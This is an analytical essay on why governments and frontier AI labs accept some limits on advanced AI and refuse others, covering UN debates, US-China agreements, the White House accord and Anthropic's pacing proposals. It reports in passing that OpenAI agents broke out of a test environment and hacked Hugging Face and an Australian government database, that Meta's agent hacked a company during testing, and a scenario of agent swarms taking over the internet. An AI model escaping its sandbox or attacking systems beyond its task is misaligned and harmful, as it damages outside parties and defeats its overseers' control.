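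President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and his administration now calls all AI "superintelligence", or SI. When American officials reject controls on superintelligence, they therefore mean controls on AI in general, not just on a future system that outperforms humans at everything.

| Form of the proposal | United States | China |
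|---|---|---|
| Global regulator or global rules | Rejects them | Favours UN-led rules in principle, but has backed no cap |
| Deliberate slowdown | Rejects it | Dismisses it |
| Call for Control, a non-binding statement | Did not sign at its launch | Did not sign at its launch |
| Two-country dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Agreed in November, not in writing | Agreed in November, by the American account |
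| Limits on China's access to advanced chips | Imposes them | Rejects them |

### A global regulator

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), French diplomats argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get, which would put it within the Council's remit. In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic came to the Council to ask for international safeguards.

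Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected proposed limits on AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he told the Council that the United States would oppose any effort to set up a "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". He added that American legislators would make rules for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people.

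Kratsios had given much the same refusal at the Security Council a year earlier, as The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI* describes, and again at an AI summit in India in February. Between the February and September speeches, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The American position stayed the same, which suggests that it doesn't depend very much on how dangerous the latest models look, or at least that one bad incident isn't enough to change it.

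One serious objection to a global regulator is that voters, including Americans, could not remove it if they disliked its decisions. Kratsios also pointed out that the US government already works with frontier labs to test new models, has set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and has clarified which law enforcement powers cover harmful uses of AI. If those measures work, a new institution would add delay but little safety.

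There is also a reasonable case that a global limit would be premature. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how to measure a model's capability, so diplomats would have to write a threshold into a treaty before engineers had agreed on one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent goes further and argues that slowing American labs would be harmful. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as blaming Chinese models for AI-based attacks and calling American labs' continued work at the frontier the best defence.

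Each of these arguments has a gap. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia can legislate for its own people, as Kratsios recommends, but its parliament has little say over how a company in San Francisco tests its models. Choosing a threshold is just as hard in American law, so the difficulty is a reason to make rules easy to revise rather than to keep them national. Bessent's point is strongest against a cap that binds only American labs. A cap that also held in China would slow attackers' models along with defenders', though it would do nothing about models attackers already have.

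China took a very different position on institutions. Five days after the Council meeting, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that China and the United States discuss rules and standards that would apply globally (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). China has also launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization. But Chinese officials have not offered to limit how capable Chinese models may become, and the foreign ministry dismissed the call for pacing from American labs as fearmongering.

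China's main worry, judging by its ambassador Fu Cong's remarks to the Council, is that a few countries will use AI rules to dominate the rest. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Fu defended every country's freedom to choose its AI technology, warned against cliques that force others to take sides, and recommended open-source models. The worry is reasonable for a country that needs American licences to buy the best chips, and for poorer countries with no frontier labs, because a group of leading states could write safety rules that also keep everyone else behind.

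China gives up very little at present by supporting the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council, and nobody will ask it to submit to a global regulator while the United States refuses to have one. Open models would also make a cap harder to enforce, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. China's statements this autumn don't show whether its government wants UN-led limits or only wants credit for supporting them.

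### Statements that bind nobody

Two days before the Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement of under 300 words, printed in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

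The initial signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The total had reached 21 countries by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) lists the most notable absentees as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India.

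The Call is very mild. It is not binding, sets no thresholds and does not itself create an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The institution that its signatories want to explore would only bring governments together when a model crossed a threshold, not order a lab to stop. None of the signatories committed to a slowdown.

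Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained the middle powers' reasoning most plainly. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. These countries would suffer from an AI disaster despite having had little influence over the companies that caused it. They also want to share in AI's benefits, and according to the text, stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access between countries.

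Their support is only weak evidence, however, that states will accept limits on their own prerogatives. None of the 20 is home to a lab at the very front of AI development, so a capability threshold would mostly restrict companies in other countries. A government gives up much less when it agrees to share control of a decision it was never going to make alone.

A missing signature does not always mean opposition. Neither France nor Britain had signed the Call at its launch. At the Security Council, however, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the dawn of the atomic age and said that the international community must now regulate it. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that the labs' own leaders had admitted that preventing disaster could not be left to them. The American refusal is clear because Kratsios explained it, but the silence of Japan and India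 does not show that they share the American view.

Miliband promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named this goal the Manchester Compact. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It does not include a cap on AI capabilities, though it could later lead to one.

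Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, even though a parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September. Kratsios instead wants each country to legislate at home, with no global structure on top. Agreeing principles first makes sense for a medium-sized country, because regulating alone could drive labs to its neighbours without making the world much safer. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a strong text, and Britain might wait years with neither a compact nor a law.

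### What the United States and China agreed with each other

While Kratsios was rejecting global governance in New York, other American officials were preparing an agreement with China, the country's main rival. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, ended a summit in Washington on 25 September by setting up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreeing to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

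Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports Secretary Bessent's description of the plan on 10 November. Either government would be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident, and Bessent expected the two to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the promised exchange happened in a loose sense. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue for officials to work through test methods.

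Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included either promise. The governments would still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

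The military promise might constrain the two governments if they took it literally. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents, and waiting for a human takes time. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. The understanding is so loose that both armed forces can probably carry on with their plans, which helps to explain why their leaders could agree to it.

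The other promise was even vaguer. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI because the technology might be "too super". According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), nobody has said what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would work on them or how they would apply.

Trump sounded more opposed to limits on AI in September than he did in Shenzhen two months later. On 19 September he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and three days later he mocked warnings about AI before the UN General Assembly and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Shortly before Xi's visit, he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he still opposed "any form of globalist regulation",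 but said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations that would not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Trump grew more tolerant of rules over these weeks, but he never accepted that an outside body could set them. Political trouble at home may have contributed to the change. WGCU's report, from the American broadcaster NPR, links the new tone to a series of technology outages that led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. Trump may also have simply been agreeable after a friendly summit, and the lack of any detail makes this hard to rule out.

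Trump's account of the Chinese position also deserves some caution. In September he said that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, and in November he said that Xi also wanted moderate regulation. On both occasions, Xi himself emphasized human control. When Trump claimed agreement on moderate rules, the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that the countries should coordinate more closely to keep AI under human control (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026, *Trump*). That reply is compatible with moderate regulation, but also with almost any other policy.

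Meanwhile, the US and China kept fighting over chips, so each can evidently discuss AI safety with a rival while trying to outdo it. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Guo called American chip controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (applying one country's law inside another), according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

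### Authority, rivalry or disbelief

Among the officials, Kratsios most clearly defends a prerogative. Trump's own reasons are mostly different: the race with China, the money at stake and doubt about the danger. Chinese officials object to chip controls on grounds of authority as well as economic harm, but they responded to the call for a slowdown by saying the fear behind it was unjustified.

Trump's reasons would be enough on their own to defeat a strict cap, even without any objection about prerogatives. If he thinks that the danger is small, that a cap would destroy trillions of dollars and that the winner of the race takes everything, letting Congress set the limit instead of a UN agency would not make the deal acceptable to him.

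Some evidence suggests that authority matters as well, and the best of it comes from how the American government has treated its own labs. Within about five weeks in the summer of 2026, the government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November Trump also said that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad. The government has therefore restricted AI companies itself while refusing to let an international body do so.

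The race alone explains this rather poorly. A delay that applies only to American labs helps China more than one that applies to both countries, so a government that cared only about its lead should prefer the mutual delay. But the summer interventions are not closely comparable to a treaty. They affected access to particular models, and the government could presumably end them at any time, whereas a treaty ceiling would restrict training for years. Being able to reverse a decision is very valuable in a race, so a government might insist on it even if it did not care about sovereignty for its own sake.

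The American attitude to the Call for Control also suggests an objection to global governance itself, not just to the material cost of limits. The text is not binding, so signing it would have cost no money and slowed no lab. Anews reported that Kratsios told the Council that dialogue must not be allowed to "drift towards global governance", and such a drift would end in a UN institution with thresholds and verification. An official who feared only the material cost of a cap could have signed the Call and fought over the thresholds later. However, an official who expected the thresholds to be expensive might also refuse to sign, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

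Bessent's explanation of the military promise suggests that the administration cares more about its rivalry with China than about protecting its authority. Asked how the United States could limit military AI with China and still win the race, he called these "two very different" things and said that the promise had nothing to do with competition. Command of the armed forces is among a state's most sensitive prerogatives, so an administration concerned mainly with its authority would probably be especially wary of promising a rival anything on that subject. This administration made the promise anyway, apparently because it did not think that doing so would affect who was ahead.

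This evidence does not show whether governments refuse limits because of how they would be enforced or because of how much they would have to give up. Everything the United States accepted from China required little sacrifice and left each government to carry out its own promises, whereas a strict cap run by an international agency would be both demanding and intrusive. The joint guardrails could separate the two explanations if negotiators proposed a demanding limit that bound both countries equally, with no outside body and no way for either to be outvoted. If Trump accepted it, the earlier refusals would look like a defence of authority. If he rejected it on the ground that the United States must stay ahead, rivalry would be the better explanation. Trump and Xi may be able to discuss the matter soon, since they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according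 to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

There is even less evidence of China's motives. China objects to the chip controls both as an exercise of American authority and as harm to Chinese companies. The controls are both, so the objection does not show which matters more. China's chip purchases are slightly more informative. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that the United States will license to them, while they try to build a chip industry of their own. Going without good chips now is a sacrifice, and it fits a government that does not want its AI to depend on American permission. It fits equally well with a plan to overtake the United States later, and Bessent is not a neutral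 source, because he defends the chip policy.

### Whether American voters want the refusal

Polls give little support to the idea that the administration resists limits on AI because voters don't want them. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology think tank, 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

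The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, asked a harder question later in 2025 and got a similar answer, with 64% of Americans saying that developers should wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable, or never build it. Some scepticism is warranted when a campaigning organisation runs a poll, since small changes in wording can change the result a good deal. But Gallup has no such stake, and both surveys came before the incidents of summer 2026, which are unlikely to have reassured people.

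These polls are evidence against the idea that voters are demanding speed. They are much weaker evidence that voters oppose Kratsios's refusal, because people can want strict safety rules and still want Congress to write them. A treaty would also need the Senate's approval, and general support for safety might not last through a campaign against foreign control of American technology.

People can also tell a pollster that they favour slower development without caring enough to change their vote. Data centres seem to have affected votes more directly. WGCU reports that voters from both parties used the November midterm elections to oppose unrestrained building, and that communities complain about pollution and noise. Trump resisted limits on building despite this opposition, and urged towns to let the companies build but make them pay. Some members of Congress want to go much further on safety.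 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. An American president could probably find public support for a limit in national law, but nobody knows whether the same voters would accept one from an international regulator.

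## How frontier labs have responded to proposed limits

A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so a frontier lab can have good reason to want a limit imposed on the whole industry from outside. In 2026 the heads of several labs asked for such a limit. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, replied that each company should decide for itself when to slow down. Nearly everything the labs have adopted so far is voluntary, even at the labs whose leaders want binding rules.

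### Calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. The signatories included senior executives. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI backed the effort as a company, saying that AI development might one day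 accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for wanting the slowdown to start immediately. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand it. The second was that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

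The essay proposes three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination between labs would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

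On the day Anthropic's CEO called for an AI slowdown, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’: Anthropic CEO urges AI slowdown* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI, also backed the call.

Musk's general support for limits has not always extended to specific proposals. Earlier in the year, Trump called off an executive order on testing models before release, then signed it a few days later with one change. Thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* reports that observers thought at the time that Musk had helped lobby against the order. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google planned an industry self-regulatory body, but dropped the plan after Musk, Huang and Zuckerberg objected that it would give too much influence to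 firms that already dominate the market, according to Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026). Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports that Musk instead proposed that leading labs let competitors test their models before release.

Zuckerberg and Huang rejected an industry-wide slowdown. Zuckerberg argued that the market already rewards safety, because people won't use agents that disobey them and labs face heavy liability if their models cause harm. Meta had delayed its agent Muse over safety concerns without waiting for others to do the same. Huang said that a company should pause if its product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

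The market argument works fairly well for harm to customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but less well for harm to outsiders. An OpenAI test harmed Hugging Face, while OpenAI's paying customers lost nothing. Meta's Muse also hacked another company during a security test in August, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Liability can cover such cases, but only if the victim discovers the attack and traces it to a lab with enough money to pay for the damage, and no lawsuit could repair the worst outcomes Amodei describes.

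### The White House accord

On 29 September both camps signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document calls for four layers of control: technical safeguards inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

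The accord sets no caps. It names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and they acknowledged in the text that governments might later turn these measures into law.

Zuckerberg drafted the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to the state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and discussed concerns about AI regulation with him. Zuckerberg then asked Huang about writing principles that the major companies could accept, and Huang helped win over the labs.

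The signatories did not agree on what they had signed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Just after agreeing to the accord, Huang and other executives privately questioned Amodei about his public AI warnings, and he replied that honesty was important (Stan, 2026, *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but didn't sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

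The accord is therefore good evidence that rival companies will accept outside auditors they choose, but no evidence that they would let an auditor stop them.

### What Anthropic proposed and what it imposed on itself

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law for frontier labs under five principles and describes Anthropic's first steps towards each. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) details the proposed law, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* covers most of the voluntary measures.

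| Proposed law for every frontier lab | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use of an advanced model | Publishes risk reports |
| Independent safety tests, with government power to block an unsafe model | Lets the non-profit METR assess its models, but makes the final decision itself |
| Evaluators inside each lab with employee-like access | Has begun working with such evaluators |
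| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor | Waits 14 days |
| Safety thresholds that a lab must meet before advancing further | Has delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if not satisfied |

The power to block releases is the most striking item because it would take the release decision away from every lab, including Anthropic. A lab that cared most about controlling its own decisions would be unlikely to propose it. But a lab risks little by proposing something that Congress shows no sign of passing. Amodei's outline also doesn't specify how unsafe a model would have to be before an official could block it, and much of what a lab would give up depends on that standard.

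Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it recommends for everyone. Amodei defends it on the grounds that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would make a lab's research 10% faster than the old one does. The lab would lose about a day and a half of progress by going without it for 14 days, and nine days of progress by going without it for 90. If the new model would double the speed of research, those losses would become 14 days and 90. The wait therefore delays research little now, but would delay it much more once each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation the wait is meant for. A lab acting alone would then be under the most pressure to shorten it.

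The pretraining delay looks like a bigger sacrifice, because six weeks is a long time in this industry and no competitor promised to match it. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Some of that work would have been worth doing anyway, and outsiders can't tell how ready the new model was in November. Still, the company announced the delay less than two weeks after listing its shares, when new investors were watching its growth closely. OpenAI has made similar choices. It paused model training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

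Labs will evidently accept delays that put them at some disadvantage, but in all these cases the company itself chose when to stop and when to start again.

### Refusals and retreats

In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not. Meta's head of global affairs said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

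Meta may have been defending its authority, since signing would have meant accepting Brussels' reading of the law. It may equally have judged the code too expensive, and it kept the option of complying in some other way. xAI signed only part of the code, which suggests that content mattered to that company at least, because the same European officials were responsible for every chapter. Meta did sign the White House accord 14 months later, which also asks for internal controls and outside review. But Meta itself wrote the accord, and the accord demands much less than the code, so the contrast does not show whether Meta cared more about who wrote the rules or how strict they were.

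Anthropic has also backed away from its own limits. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to hold back risky models until it had adequate safeguards. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for level four. The original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which the newer policy lacked.

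In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept going. This is a reasonable argument about effects, since a careful lab that drops out leaves the frontier to less careful ones. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026 a pause had become a realistic prospect and would have required the company to give up far more.

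Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model, although it had given up its promise to pause and kept only the option. One would expect this of a lab that wants to be careful on its own terms, whereas a lab that put speed first would not have delayed the model.

In the latest case, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency, the US government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The labs had already told the government about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a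 pause.

The labs at least partly addressed the government's concern about secrecy without publicly giving up control of the research. Lost revenue is an unlikely explanation, because neither company sells much cryptography. They may have thought a pause would do no good, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued the same month. She said that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, and that people need time to replace weak codes. The labs have not said they refused the request, and they may have told the agency more than they told the public.

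### The Pentagon's objection to a company's limits

In their dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon regarded Anthropic's limits on its use of Claude as an intrusion. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* recounts. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure.

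Pentagon officials said at the time that they had no interest in either use. If that was true, the restriction would hardly have affected them, and they were objecting to letting a supplier decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that objection when he accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. There is a serious argument for his view, since voters can remove a government that misuses its army but have no similar power over a company that refuses to equip it. Anthropic could answer that any supplier may decide what it sells and on what terms, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

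Within hours, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI. Altman said that this agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. If these limits were equivalent to Anthropic's, the Pentagon had rejected a contractor's limits that it already accepted in its own rules. The case would then come close to testing whether the Pentagon's response to a limit depends on who sets it. But critics doubted that OpenAI's terms were as strict as Anthropic's, and some officials already disliked Anthropic for other reasons.

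Nine months later, Trump and Xi reached their understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. The administration had refused a similar limit from Anthropic, an American company, but accepted a looser version from China, its main rival. The understanding left each government to police itself, which Anthropic's contract terms would not have allowed.

Anthropic lost government business that it could have kept by agreeing to two uses the Pentagon said it didn't want. Companies too will sometimes accept a material loss to keep control of a decision, though Anthropic presented the two uses as matters of conscience and never claimed a general right to control its customers.

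### Why labs accept some limits and refuse others

One explanation is that labs, like governments, defend a right to decide for themselves. Zuckerberg and Huang fit this explanation best. Both approve of a company choosing to pause an unsafe product, as Meta has done, but they reject a rule from Congress that would require it.

Like governments, though, labs may want to keep control only in case they need it. A company can end a voluntary pause as soon as a competitor releases something better, while a legal pause lasts until an official lifts it.

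The explanation also fits Amodei badly, since he has asked for officials who could overrule Anthropic. A fear of falling behind fits much better. Labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather all slow down than all race, but each does best by racing while the others slow. A lab in that position can be expected to do little alone but support a strict rule for everyone. Anthropic imposes 14 days on itself and wants 60 to 90 for the industry. It abandoned its unilateral promise to pause, saying that others would not follow, and it now asks Congress to make them do so.

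Equal treatment is not all that labs want, though, since Zuckerberg does not favour even an industry-wide slowdown. One reason may be that Meta's models are not among the strongest, so a slowdown would delay its chance to catch up. Huang has even less to gain, because Nvidia sells chips to all the labs and would be hurt by any limit that reduced demand for chips. When Amodei's September essay came out, several large AI stocks fell by 4% to 8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Both men may also sincerely think the danger is small, which alone would explain their refusal.

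The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said large developers already support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. Those measures let others see what a lab is doing but leave decisions about what to do to the lab. Liccardo did not mention a power to block models among the measures developers support.

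Labs therefore seem more willing to accept outside scrutiny than to let outsiders make decisions for them, though how much evaluators actually get to see is a separate question. The right-to-decide explanation predicts this pattern, but labs may also prefer audits because they are less burdensome than vetoes. A lab that supported audits but opposed a veto even when the law bound every competitor, including those abroad, would give stronger evidence that it valued the right to decide.

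### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics are more cynical and say that labs want rules that protect their lead. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense, and Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluations but objects to limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," Dorsey wrote. Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks called the pacing campaign "a ninja move" that could serve both safety and business.

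Critics can find some support in Amodei's September essay, where he argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Readers who already trust Anthropic will see an attempt to make caution commercially viable, while those who don't will notice that a general slowdown preserves the current ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public.

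The details of the proposals weaken the charge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as wanting a federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states could go further in most areas. Amodei also says that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company looking for protection would normally want a single national rule and immunity for following it.

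The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would also fall on the biggest companies. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed organisation for continuous assessment. amuseonx also reports that OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the bill.

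The newsletter, which is partisan and favours light regulation, still warns that there may be too few assessors. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, a challenger that has just crossed the threshold could run out of money while it waits. The point is sound. A rule can favour incumbents even if everyone who asked for it was thinking of safety. Congress can address the problem by licensing more assessors or setting deadlines, without having to determine Amodei's or Altman's motives.

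Self-interest can also lead companies to oppose limits. Meta and Nvidia are incumbents too, and they want no new law. A charge of capture based only on who would profit applies equally to Huang, who would sell more chips without a slowdown.

### The charge that the proposals are too weak

Other critics think the labs have asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that "Blog posts are nice" but laws are better. The investor Gene Munster expects no real slowdown, and compared the September proposal to cutting a car's speed from 200 miles an hour to 195.

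The blogger thezvi agrees with much of Amodei's outline but doubts that it would have much effect. The major labs already test their models and mostly let outsiders test them too, so a duty to test changes little unless someone can act on a bad result. A lab could also write a risk report that met the law's wording but revealed nothing. thezvi thinks Anthropic has already shown how to do this, by preparing one framework for a California safety law and keeping another for its real decisions.

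This criticism is strong against risk reports and embedded evaluators, which produce information, but weaker against the power to block and the 60 to 90 day wait. Those two measures would constrain a lab whatever it reported, as long as Congress set a clear standard and gave officials enough staff to apply it. Amodei's outline does not yet include such a standard.

Amodei rejects calls for a full stop, arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose great benefits, and that careful companies can build AI safely. The November essay promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The last two reasons would still apply if every country paused together and verification were perfect, so Amodei's objection to a ban does not rest only on China.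 The blogger wants Amodei to say plainly whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable, and finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that AI can be built safely.

The charges of capture and of weakness could both be right, since a law might impose audits that a small competitor can barely afford and still leave the largest labs free to build something dangerous. Raising the size threshold would address the burden on competitors, and a clear power to halt training would address the danger. A lab that supported both changes would be hard to accuse of seeking either capture or weak rules.

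### Whether voluntary limits forestall laws

Instead of refusing limits, a company that wants to keep control of its decisions can adopt a mild limit before anyone imposes a strict one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used survey experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials to test whether this works. Learning that companies had adopted even a fairly modest voluntary programme to reduce their environmental harm made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

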